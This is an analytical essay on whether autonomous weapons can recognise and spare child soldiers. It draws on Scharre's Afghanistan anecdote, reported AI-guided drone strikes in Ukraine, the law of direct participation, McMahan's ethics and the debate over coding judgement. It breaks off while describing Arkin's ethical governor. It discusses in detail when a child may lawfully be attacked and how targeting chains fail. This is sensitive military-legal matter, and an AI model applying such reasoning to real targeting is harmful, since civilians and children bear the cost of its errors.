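# Can an autonomous weapon recognise a child soldier? Common sense, context and unusual cases in targeting

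## A child scout in Afghanistan and the question the case raises

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and enemy radars. Newer kinds carry cameras and software that can pick out vehicles and people. Critics object that such a weapon could follow its targeting rules correctly and still kill someone a sensible soldier would spare. A much-discussed example comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon.

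Burt (2018), in *Book review*, a notice of Scharre's book on the subject, dates the episode to 2004. Scharre himself tells it in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, the transcript of a public talk. His sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border by night to watch for Taliban fighters crossing into Afghanistan. At sunrise the men found that they had little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of perhaps five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around them, looking at them while they looked at her. Her behaviour made her purpose fairly plain, and the chirp of a radio later confirmed that she was reporting on them. She left. Not long afterwards fighters arrived, the gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to withdraw. (Burt has the soldiers simply moving off to a safer place. Nothing in the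 argument turns on the difference.)

Afterwards the men discussed what to do if it happened again. They could catch the person and search for a radio, to learn whether the enemy already knew their position or whether they still had a couple of hours. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. The soldiers had a middle course, a search, that a small armed drone lacks, since it can only attack, wait or leave.

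Scharre holds that shooting her would have been lawful because, as he reads the laws of war, a person's conduct makes them a target regardless of age. He also holds that shooting her would have been wrong, because she knew no better and others had pressed her into scouting. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

The legal premise alone does not show that Scharre's machine would kill the girl. The law permits an attack but does not require one, so a machine that held its fire would have complied just as fully. The machine would kill her only if its designers had programmed it to attack whenever the law permits. It would also have to recognise that she was a scout, which would be difficult from the sight of a child with two goats.

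### Three claims inside "a machine lacks common sense"

The complaint that machines lack common sense runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is about perception. The system fails to detect the facts that matter, such as the figure on the hillside being little more than a metre tall. Another is about interpretation. The system detects a child, some goats and a radio, but does not infer that the child is reporting a position or that an adult has almost certainly sent her. The third is about restraint. The system interprets the whole situation correctly and fires anyway, because nothing in its design makes her age or the coercion count against an attack that its rules allow.

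Scharre's prediction is about restraint. In Michigan Public's *Autonomous Weapons Would Take Warfare To A New Domain, Without Humans*, a radio interview, he described the worry that machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy, and that using them would remove a powerful check on killing. But his example assumes a fairly capable machine. A crude system might have detected a small unarmed person with livestock and left her alone only because it missed that she was scouting. A somewhat better system that could link a radio to spotting but was poor at judging age would shoot her. Improving one ability can therefore make the outcome worse if the others lag behind.

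The remedies differ too. More training pictures of children will not help if the designers have instructed the weapon to attack every lawful target it finds, and instructing it never to attack children will not help if it cannot tell a child from a short adult at a distance.

Between the camera and the shot lie several steps, and the girl could have died, or survived, because of an error at any of them:

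1. A sensor, usually an ordinary or thermal camera, records the scene. Distance, dust and poor light limit what any later step has to work with.
2. Software detects that part of the image shows a person and follows that person from frame to frame.
3. Software classifies the person: adult or child, armed or unarmed.
4. Something has to interpret the conduct. Walking in a circle with goats is herding, and it may also be reconnaissance.
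5. A rule settles whether an attack is permitted.
6. A further decision settles whether to use that permission. The Rangers' restraint belongs here.
7. Alongside all of this, a check on the system's own reliability should register that the case is an odd one, so that the weapon holds fire or refers the matter to a person.

Small error rates add up along such a chain. If five steps each go right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five go right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real errors are not independent, since one blurred image can spoil several steps at once, and many errors do not lead to a shot. Still, a good score on one step, such as detecting people, is little evidence that the whole chain is reliable. Many weapons now in service skip most of the steps and go straight from detection to attack.

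### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual reference point is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can continue without that operator's input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 directive said "human operator" and the new version drops the word "human", though it still defines an operator as a person.

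Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 original, as he mentions in the introduction to his commentary on the new text (Scharre, 2023). The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised the concern that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. For now, the 2023 definition is still widely used. Lundgren and Wood (2026) take it as their model of the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a philosophical paper drafted in November 2026.

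Lundgren and Wood also point out that the definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radars, and even landmines. Scharre's talk divides such weapons into semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person has chosen a particular target and the weapon steers itself there. With a fully autonomous one, the person knows only that targets are probably somewhere in the area. His example is Israel's Harpy drone, which can search over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours and dive on any enemy radar it finds. Shipboard guns with an automatic mode shoot down whatever approaches at the height and speed of a missile. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences of this sort.

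Such weapons can work without understanding people because their targets are machines with distinctive signatures and because the setting rules out many other objects. As Scharre says, a large metal object under the sea is a military submarine and cannot be a hospital. It may still be one's own submarine. A hillside does not narrow the possibilities in this way, because the same person there can be both a goatherd and a scout.

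Hardware alone does not always distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require a person to choose the target.

### Written rules and learned ones

How a weapon would treat the girl depends heavily on how its makers built the software. In a hand-written rule system, programmers spell out every step, such as treating an object as a missile if it approaches above a certain speed and below a certain height. Anyone with the code can read the rule and work out what the weapon will do in a given case. But the rules can go wrong in cases nobody had in mind. A rule such as "attack any person who is reporting our position" would cover a five-year-old because its author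 never pictured one.

A learned system gets its rules from examples. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, explains that such a system finds patterns in large amounts of data, which lets it handle situations its makers did not anticipate but also means that nobody can fully predict its behaviour. It handles new situations best when they resemble the examples it learned from.

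The basic component is a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a numerical score. Engineers build one from training data, in this case thousands of images that people have labelled "river", "military truck" or "person" (Kramer's examples). A procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match the people's labels as often as possible. No one writes a description of a truck into the program, and it is hard to work one out from the numbers afterwards. In a weapon, designers would add a threshold, such as allowing an attack when the score for "enemy fighter" passes 0.9.

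Now put the girl in front of it. If the list contains only "fighter", "civilian" and "vehicle", the output will be one of those three, however badly they fit a child whom adults have sent to spy. She is also likely to be an out-of-distribution case, meaning a single case of a kind that was absent or very rare in the training data. An ordinary classifier returns a label and a score for such a case just as it does for a familiar one, and the score can be high. (A broader mismatch between the situations in the data and those in use goes by the name of distribution shift.)

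Collecting more data does not automatically fix this. The Ukrainian news article *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. The footage covers aircraft, types of vehicle and activity on the ground in varied weather and terrain, but it probably shows few small children scouting for one side.

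Such children are less rare in war. The term "child soldier" now usually means anyone under 18 whom an armed force or group has recruited or uses in any role, including scout, porter or cook. The United Nations' *A Year of Unthinkable Suffering* (2026) counts 6,607 verified cases of children recruited or used in 2025. The true number is higher. Xinhua's *UN reports record number of child victims in armed conflict in 2025* (2026) reports the UN's caution that verified cases do not represent the full scale. The total does not separate scouts from riflemen, or six-year-olds from seventeen-year-olds, so we cannot tell from it how often a case like Scharre's arises. The UN report also lists the growing use of AI in targeting among the risks to children.

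### What autonomous drones have done in Ukraine

Two events that came to light in 2026 mean the discussion can now draw on reported events and not only predictions, though the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

The earlier one is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, apparently in mid-2024. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), an opinion article in favour of a treaty, ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers, with AI identifying the targets. This account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist. Сизов, retelling that interview, adds that the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered the area, and that wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026)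 presents the story as a manufacturer's claim, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies it with "if confirmed".

That caution is right. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology, and bodies found later do not show what the software had identified before each strike. Kramer reports that Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems, citing Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister. That makes such a test more believable but does not confirm this one. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the strikes involved no decision like the one Scharre faced on the mountain. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area. Before take-off, people had made the only judgement about who was in that field.

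The evidence for the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is much stronger, because Kramer's report draws on the wreckage and on interviews with investigators. A small Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Experts and officials told Kramer that Russian operators had chosen the station and that the drone was to pick its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

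The drones had no antennas, which rules out a pilot steering by radio but would also fit an older type that flies to fixed coordinates. They carried a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. The computer shows only that the drones had the capacity for onboard targeting. Only the code could establish that they chose their own targets. The module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found in it both terrain images for navigation and the types of object that the drone was trained to recognise and attack. The public has only the officials' account of this. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon more modestly as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

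Ruberry's (2026) short item, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, overstates the drone's autonomy. The drone would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, since it was meant to select its final target alone. But people had picked the place, and the software did not select the three people who died, who were near a wall that the drone failed to clear.

According to Kramer, some experts argue that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because even an imperfect weapon that can make a decision before it strikes is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb that hits whatever is there. The comparison with artillery is fair, but it depends on software that looks for people who should not be hit and breaks off the attack if it finds them. The officials' description of the Zaporizhzhia module does not mention any such software.

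## What law and ethics say about attacking a child who fights

Software that breaks off an attack when it finds people who should not be hit needs a definition of those people. The law of war starts from distinction, the rule that forces may attack fighters and military objects but never civilians. Most children are plainly civilians. A child who fights is harder to classify because of a gap in the treaties, which René Provost of McGill University's law faculty describes in an essay republished by the Royal Society of Canada. The treaties forbid armed forces and groups to recruit children under 15, and they give special protection to children captured after fighting. But they have no rule for when a child is holding a rifle or a radio and an enemy has to decide whether to shoot.

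### Membership and conduct

Anyone, adult or child, can lose protection from attack by belonging to a fighting force or by taking a direct part in the fighting.

Membership is fairly simple to determine for a state's regular army. Its soldiers are lawful targets, even when asleep, until they surrender or are put out of action by capture, wounds or sickness. Armed groups such as the Taliban rarely have enrolment papers or consistent uniforms, so lawyers disagree about who belongs. In its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the Geneva Conventions, proposed that only people with a "continuous combat function" count as members. This means a lasting role in the group that involves direct fighting, so a recruiter or a fundraiser remains a civilian. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses a wider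 category, classing members of a hostile armed group as combatants, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security.

Birhane's *Targeting of Children in Non-International Armed Conflicts* cites research showing that relatively few child soldiers only fight. Many fetch water, cook, clean or carry loads, so a child soldier is not necessarily a lawful target. Courts have sometimes blurred this distinction. When the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of using children in hostilities, it read participation broadly enough to include couriers and children doing domestic work at the front. This reading made it easier to punish recruiters, but critics warned that applying it to targeting would expose those children to attack.

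Conduct is the other route. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection for as long as the participation lasts. No treaty defines the phrase, so the ICRC set out three tests, and an act must pass all of them:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
2. Direct causation: the act would bring about that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific coordinated operation that would.
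3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other.

These tests are an interpretation and are not legally binding. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that they give too much weight to humanitarian concerns over military necessity and define direct participation too narrowly. Accepting that criticism would widen the class of targets, so the ICRC's narrower tests are useful to apply to Scharre's case. If the girl is a target under them, she is likely to be one under the broader American view too.

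### Applying the tests to the girl with the radio

The harm test is easy to meet. The ICRC counts almost any consequence that hinders military operations, and its examples include passing on tactical information for an attack. The harm only has to be likely. Reporting the position of a hidden sniper team would qualify.

Causation is less certain. The ICRC considers that one of several lookouts in an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without that person. Its experts also discussed a civilian woman who kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. They focused on how important her information was to carrying out that attack. The girl resembles this woman if fighters were already preparing to attack and waiting for her report. If an elder had merely sent her to find out who the strangers were, her task was closer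 to general intelligence gathering, which does not normally cause a civilian to lose protection. The Rangers could not tell which it was. Fighters turned up soon afterwards, which makes the first explanation more likely, but the Rangers did not have that evidence while she was walking round them.

The child's age mostly does not help her under the belligerent nexus test, which concerns the purpose of the act, not the state of mind of the person doing it. The ICRC therefore says that civilians forced to take part, and children below the lawful recruitment age, may lose their protection. Almost all of its experts agreed that soldiers cannot reliably work out a civilian's motives during an operation.

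There is an exception for people who are totally unaware of the part they are playing, such as a driver who does not know that there is a bomb in the vehicle. A five-year-old told by adults to walk past some men and talk into a radio might understand hardly more than that driver. If so, she arguably kept her protection, and Scharre's view of the law is too confident. But the comparison is imperfect, because the driver does not know the bomb exists, whereas the girl presumably knew that she was watching men and telling someone about them. Neither a soldier nor a camera could tell from across a hillside how much more she understood.

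It would also have been lawful to attack her only for a short time. Participation covers the journeys out and back where these belong to the operation, and it ends when the person puts the equipment away and turns to something else. The next morning, with goats and no radio, she would be protected again. Lawyers call this loss and return of protection the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no threat at the time, but the US manual firmly rejects it, as Provost's *L'attaque directe d'enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire* (2018) points out. If adults had sent her out every day, an enemy might argue that she had acquired a continuous combat function and could be attacked at any time. The ICRC requires lasting integration into the armed group for that, which a village child living with her family would usually lack.

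Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be considered a civilian if their status is in doubt. The ICRC applies the same presumption when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The American position has moved closer to this. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* describes a significant change that bars commanders from attacking a person unless the available information, assessed in good faith, indicates direct participation.

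While she circled them, the Rangers had little to go on but a small girl, two goats and a long stare. Their suspicion was reasonable, but so was the explanation that a child was curious about armed strangers, and a shot at that point would have been hard to justify under either version of the rule. The chirp of her radio was better evidence, but by Scharre's account the men realised only later what the sound was. A weapon with only a camera would have missed it altogether, and should then have gone on treating her as a civilian. (How a designer might turn doubt into a firing threshold is a separate problem.)

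### Whether age changes the law

The prevailing view is that a child's age does not protect a child who fights from attack. Section 4.20.5.3 of the US manual, which Provost quotes, provides that whether a civilian is taking a direct part "does not depend on that person's age". Pack (2016), in *Targeting Child Soldiers*, surveyed existing international law and reached the same conclusion for child combatants and for children who take part as civilians. Matthew Happold, whose book on child soldiers Birhane quotes, wrote that children in combat may be "shot, shelled, bombed or bayoneted" like anyone else. The practical case for this view is that children can kill. The first American soldier killed in Afghanistan was reportedly a Special Forces sergeant shot by a 14-year-old.

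Several lawyers think the law should be different, or already is if read properly. Mégret, in *Targeting Child Soldiers* (2013), asks the reader to imagine a commander bombing a training camp and killing hundreds of children who have fought before but are in no position to fight now. Something like this may have happened in 2006, when a Sri Lankan government aircraft bombed what the government called a Tamil Tiger training camp, reportedly killing 61 minors, most of them girls, though the facts are disputed. Mégret proposes treating child soldiers rather like military medics or chaplains, as members of the force whom an enemy may attack only while they participate in hostilities. He admits that he knows of no state practice supporting this, and he doubts that breaking such a rule could be a war crime today.

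Pack objected that Mégret had left out the word "direct", so that a child who merely cooked for a group might count as participating. The objection seems misplaced, since Mégret specifies participation in the sense that applies to civilians, and for civilians only direct participation counts. Provost raises a more serious difficulty when he argues that some children fight continuously and as effectively as adults. His example is the West Side Boys, the largely child militia that captured a British patrol in Sierra Leone. Pack's own proposal is narrower than Mégret's. It would give extra protection only to children under 12, and an enemy could target them only in self-defence.

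*Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?* (Nicholson, 2016) makes a different argument about children under 15, based on a 2014 International Criminal Court ruling in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander. The charges included the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers, so the judges had to decide whether those children had lost the law's protection by belonging to an armed group. The judges held that the children had not. International law's ban on recruiting such children is meant to protect them, so it would make little sense for unlawful recruitment to remove their protection. Nicholson infers that under-15s stay civilians whatever group they have joined, and that an enemy may attack them only while they are directly participating in hostilities.

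The inference is attractive, but it rests on a single pre-trial decision about rape, not attack. Protecting a girl in a militia from rape does not put enemy soldiers at risk, whereas protecting an armed 14-year-old from attack may get some of them killed. Nicholson accepts that one case does not settle the law, and that protecting such children from attack would give them an odd mixed status if they also kept combatants' privileges. New Zealand's military manual reportedly takes a similar position even for children in regular armies, but notes that the law does not require it.

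Provost's own proposal would change the evidence an attacker needs and the means they may use, but not the child's legal status. The fact that a possible target appears to be a child should by itself raise a doubt under Article 50(1), so an attacker would need clearer facts on harm, causation and nexus than for an adult. Less evidence would be enough to show that a child had stopped taking part. An adult fighter running from a battle may be regrouping, but a child doing the same is more plausibly just running away. If the child is still a lawful target, the attacker must choose the least harmful means that would achieve the military aim. Provost derives this last duty from the ban on unnecessary suffering. The original French term is *maux superflus*, and *maux* can mean evils as well as injuries, so a killing that serves no real need could fall under the ban.

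Provost tests the idea on two cases. In one, a government drone spots a uniformed child of the FARC, the Colombian rebel army, asleep against a tree with a gun next to him. In the other, a child in civilian clothes runs at Ugandan government troops while firing an AK-47. Everyone in this debate accepts that the troops may shoot the charging child. There is hardly time for anything else, and Provost thinks wounding or capturing the child would be unlikely to stop the attack.

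They disagree about the sleeping boy. Under the ordinary rule, a member of a fighting force remains a lawful target while asleep, because he has not surrendered. Provost would require the government to identify the specific military advantage of killing this boy and show that no less harmful option was available. Birhane adds that killing a child fighter who is not fighting at that moment could be unlawful if capture is possible. This is part of a wider dispute over whether soldiers must ever capture rather than kill. Ryan Goodman, a law professor, has argued that they sometimes must. Michael Schmitt, another specialist in the law of war, replies that armies often prefer capture as policy but that the law does not require it. Under the ICRC's middle position, forces need not run extra risks to take an armed enemy alive, but killing one when there is manifestly no need would "defy basic notions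 of humanity".

A drone cannot capture anybody. If "available" means available to the drone, an army could avoid Provost's duty by sending drones instead of patrols. The duty has force only if it covers what the army as a whole could have done, including continuing to watch the boy until a patrol arrived.

| Position | Sleeping child in uniform | Charging child with a rifle | Girl with the radio |
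|---|---|---|---|
| Age is irrelevant (US manual) | May be attacked | May be attacked | May be attacked if she is taking a direct part |
| Mégret | Protected | May be attacked | May be attacked while taking part |
| Nicholson, for under-15s | Protected | May be attacked | May be attacked while taking part |
| Pack's proposal, for under-12s | Protected | May be attacked in self-defence | Depends on whether her report justifies self-defence |
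| Provost | Only with a clear military need and no milder option | May be attacked | Protected if a search or withdrawal would serve |

The proposals of Mégret and Nicholson would protect many children in camps and barracks but not the girl, because she was taking part in hostilities at the time. Provost's proposal would probably protect her, because the Rangers could have searched her or moved.

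Armies have mostly improvised their responses to child soldiers. Canada's Joint Doctrine Note 2017-01 is reputedly the first official military doctrine on the subject, according to Provost's 2018 article. It deals mainly with encounters and acknowledges that professional soldiers may hesitate to fire on children. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Aide-Memoire* (2024) records an order to include the note in all future training and operations, and a 2023 supplement on preventing recruitment. Its definition of a child soldier expressly includes spies, so it would cover a girl whom an armed group had used as a scout. Such doctrine can change how a country's troops act without changing whom the law of war allows them to attack.

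### What soldiers owe a child who threatens them

Many people feel that shooting the girl would be wrong even if it were legal. In *Child Soldiers*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2006) tries to explain why, and how much risk soldiers should accept to avoid shooting her.

Traditional just war theory holds that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because they pose a threat. A child with a rifle poses the same threat as an adult, so the theory permits killing the child too. McMahan thinks a threat alone cannot justify killing in self-defence, because someone who fights back against an unjustified attack also threatens the attacker, yet has not given up the right to live. On his view, a person must at least pose an unjust threat to lose that right.

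A person is liable to attack if attacking them would not wrong them. McMahan argues that even posing an unjust threat does not make someone liable unless they are morally responsible for it. Suppose a villain slips a man a drug that destroys his self-control and sends him to kill an innocent woman. She can save herself by killing either of them. Almost everyone would say that she should kill the villain, although the drugged man is the one attacking her. McMahan concludes that someone with no responsibility for a threat is morally like an innocent bystander. He admits that this conflicts with common sense, including his own intuition that one may kill such an attacker to survive.

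He then describes a boy of eight whom armed men force to kill his best friend in front of the village. They abduct and indoctrinate him, and a few years later they drug him and send him to fight with an automatic weapon. If the boy cannot resist the order to fight, he is not liable to be attacked, and killing him needs a different justification, such as preventing a much greater evil. Soldiers facing him must accept more danger to themselves to harm him less. A commander might even be obliged to choose tactics that would predictably get more of his own troops killed.

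McMahan thinks most child soldiers bear some responsibility, and therefore some liability, though both are usually reduced. Parents hold quite young children responsible to a degree, and a 17-year-old differs little from a 19-year-old. An aim important enough to justify killing a highly responsible fighter may not justify killing a barely responsible one, and soldiers should take greater risks to spare the less responsible fighter.

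McMahan also raises an objection that he cannot fully answer. Someone takes a drug expecting a pleasant high, but it makes him attack a stranger. He is only slightly to blame, but if one of the two must die, his slight responsibility seems enough to decide that it should be him. By the same reasoning, soldiers who have done nothing wrong need not die to spare a child who is even minimally responsible. McMahan calls this a harsh doctrine. He concludes that when either the soldiers or the child must die, restraint may be an act of mercy towards children who have "hardly had a chance at life", rather than a duty.

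The girl is an easier case. She was years younger than the boy in McMahan's example, and adults had evidently sent her. The Rangers could search her or leave, so they did not have to choose between her life and theirs, and the objection from slight responsibility does not apply. They still took a real risk by letting her go, as the gunfight showed. An uncrewed weapon has no life of its own to protect, so the case for firing early depends entirely on danger to people elsewhere. McMahan assumes that the child's side is fighting for an unjust cause. If its cause is just, he thinks its enemies have no justification for fighting at all.

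A more practical objection is that if soldiers hold fire, armed groups have a reason to recruit more children and put them in front of those soldiers. Birhane accepts the concern but replies that groups already recruit children in large numbers and that soldiers already hesitate, so limited extra protection would add little to the incentive. That is plausible for soldiers, whose hesitation varies from one person to the next, but less so for an autonomous weapon. A weapon that never fired on anyone it classified as a child would behave the same way every time, and a group that discovered this could send children on every scouting trip. This danger is a reason to limit the protection, for instance by allowing fire at a child who is shooting, but a poor reason to kill a five-year-old whose recruiters treated her as expendable. Mégret similarly argues that when one side commits the crime of using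 civilians as human shields, the attacker is still responsible for those civilians.

Children may also be near a target without being targets themselves. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Its wording does not distinguish children from adults. For *Collateral kids* (2024), Provost and Wijenayake interviewed ten serving or retired military personnel from five countries, including Canada, Israel and Sri Lanka, and found that none were indifferent to the presence of children. They argue that the law, read as a whole, requires a child's life to count for more than an adult's, but nobody has settled how much more. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, complained that a lawyer needs numbers to instruct soldiers and asked whether one dead child equals one dead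 adult or five.

### Legal bars and moral reasons

Age is one of several extenuating circumstances, facts that count against attacking someone who otherwise looks like a target. Some of them make an attack illegal however useful it would be:

- Surrender. Retreat is different, since a fighter withdrawing from an attack is still part of it.
- Capture.
- Wounds or sickness that leave a person unable to fight. A wounded man who keeps shooting remains a target.
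- The end of a civilian's direct participation, at least for those who accept the revolving door.
- Unresolved doubt about whether the person is a civilian or is taking part.
- Complete loss of control or knowledge, as with a person whom fighters physically hold in front of them as a shield, or the driver who knows nothing of the bomb.

Coercion short of that last case is only a moral reason for restraint. Mégret notes that a conscript remains a lawful target even if the conscription broke international law, and the ICRC takes the same view of civilians forced to take part in the fighting. A threat to kill a boy's parents may remove most of his blame without restoring any of his legal protection. Under the prevailing view, youth is also only a moral reason, as are indoctrination and drugs. At a 2013 roundtable that Birhane describes, retired US Army officers said soldiers would look very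 hard for an alternative to killing a child, even at extra risk to themselves. Almost everyone present called this a moral obligation, not a legal one.

A weapon could therefore comply with every item on the list and still kill the girl, once it had good evidence that she was sending reports to support an attack. The law would permit killing her but not require it, so a further instruction is needed to spare her reliably. Armies already issue such instructions as rules of engagement, the national orders on when troops may use force. The ICRC points out that these rules can forbid lethal force even against people taking a direct part in hostilities. An order not to fire on anyone who appears to be under 12 would protect her whatever lawyers concluded about her use of the radio, provided the weapon could recognise that she was a child.

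## Whether judgement can be written down as rules

An order to spare anyone who looks under 12 would not cover a boy of thirteen whom adults had sent on the same errand as the girl, and it would protect a ten-year-old who was about to throw a grenade. The author of the order could add exceptions, and then exceptions to those. Some critics of autonomous weapons think this process never ends, because nobody can write down good judgement in war as a set of rules. Their argument runs like this:

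1. Whether it is right to attack a person can depend on facts that no finite list of rules, written in advance, fully captures.
2. A machine acts only on what people have specified for it.
3. So a machine will sometimes attack when it should hold fire, or hold fire when it should attack.

Premise 1 has to be about rules that a machine could apply by checking facts it can detect. "Attack only when it is right to attack" is a single rule with no exceptions, but it is useless to a programmer because applying it takes the judgement it was supposed to replace.

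The conclusion also leaves open how often the machine will go wrong, and in which direction. A weapon programmed never to attack people would make plenty of mistakes, but it would not deliberately attack a child. The conclusion implies wrongful killing only if we also assume that an army wants the weapon to attack people in places where fighters and civilians mix.

### Two versions of the argument

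The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, lists three things that robots lack and would need in order to respect distinction:

- Adequate senses. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers may show that something is a human being, but not much more. British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.
- A definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write out in full, like a knitting pattern, but Sharkey finds no such procedure in the law of war. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian negatively, as someone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter.
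- Common-sense reasoning and awareness of the battlefield, which a robot would still lack if its senses were perfect.

Sharkey (2009) remarks in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" would be fine if only someone could tell the computer what a civilian is. He adds that there are endless situations in which force would be wrong, such as when fighters have forced children to carry empty rifles or when insurgents are burying their dead. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that the rules of war involve subjective decisions and often need human judgement.

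Of Sharkey's objections, the one about sensing has held up least well. He expected only limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years, but drone software can already pick out people and vehicles. The problem of the missing definition is slightly different from the one he describes. A programmer could quickly enter the Protocol's categories into a computer, but they depend on facts such as membership of an armed group, which even better cameras will not show. Better inference might establish those facts.

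In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a more sweeping argument. They argued that a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce that judgement to an exhaustive list of principles, which nobody can do. John Danaher sets out their argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). They draw on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of separate instructions could reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge people use to make decisions.

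Purves and his co-authors believe that their argument, if correct, applies to every future machine, "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Sharkey is more careful and allows that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. Danaher finds some plausibility in the claim about morality but is not certain of it, and he notes that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved. His caution looks wise, because computers now hold conversations and describe photographs, though nobody could have written out the instructions for either.

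### Why rules run out

Premise 1 has roots in both legal and moral philosophy. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He attributed it to the fact that people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. When a child brings a toy car to the park, someone has to choose between keeping the park quiet and letting the child enjoy the toy.

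A rule about attacking scouts has the same weakness if its author never had to decide how much military advantage would justify killing a five-year-old. But Hart also thought that most cases are plain ones in which rules work well, so open texture is a reason to expect some hard cases but not to think they are common.

Lawmakers often use words that leave a choice for later. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives the example of a duty in Additional Protocol I to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. How demanding this rule is depends on how strictly "reasonable" is read. Soldiers learn roughly what the word means from others in their profession, but a programmer has to replace it with something definite, and so has to make the choice that the lawmakers avoided.

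Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism goes further than Hart. According to the 2013 handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, it originally held that there are "no substantial, finite, exceptionless moral principles". Dancy bases this mainly on what *Particularism in Ethics* calls reason holism, the idea that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. A man walking towards a checkpoint usually looks more dangerous the closer he gets, but if his hands are in the air, coming closer makes it more likely that he is surrendering. A program that added a fixed number of points to a threat score for "approaching" would get one of these cases wrong.

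A programmer could reply by splitting the fact into "approaching with hands raised" and "approaching otherwise" and scoring each separately. Dancy would expect further facts to upset those scores too. His critics answer that some reasons always count on the same side, such as the fact that an act causes suffering. The youth of a possible target seems to be another, since it always counts against shooting, even when something else outweighs it. But the argument against coding judgement doesn't depend on Dancy's strong claim. Even if each reason always counted on the same side, someone would still have to say how much it weighs against the others. The disputes over how much more a child's life counts than an adult's show that no one is close to doing that.

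### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write such rules for a weapon is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built as a prototype with US Army funding. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. One part of the weapon's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before it reaches the controls:

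1. The governor receives the proposed attack, any outside intelligence, and labels from the perception software. Each label comes with a certainty score, for instance "combatant, 0.93". Before the mission, people set a threshold that the score must reach.
2. It turns this information into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
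3. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, and changing these takes a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for that mission. If even one prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
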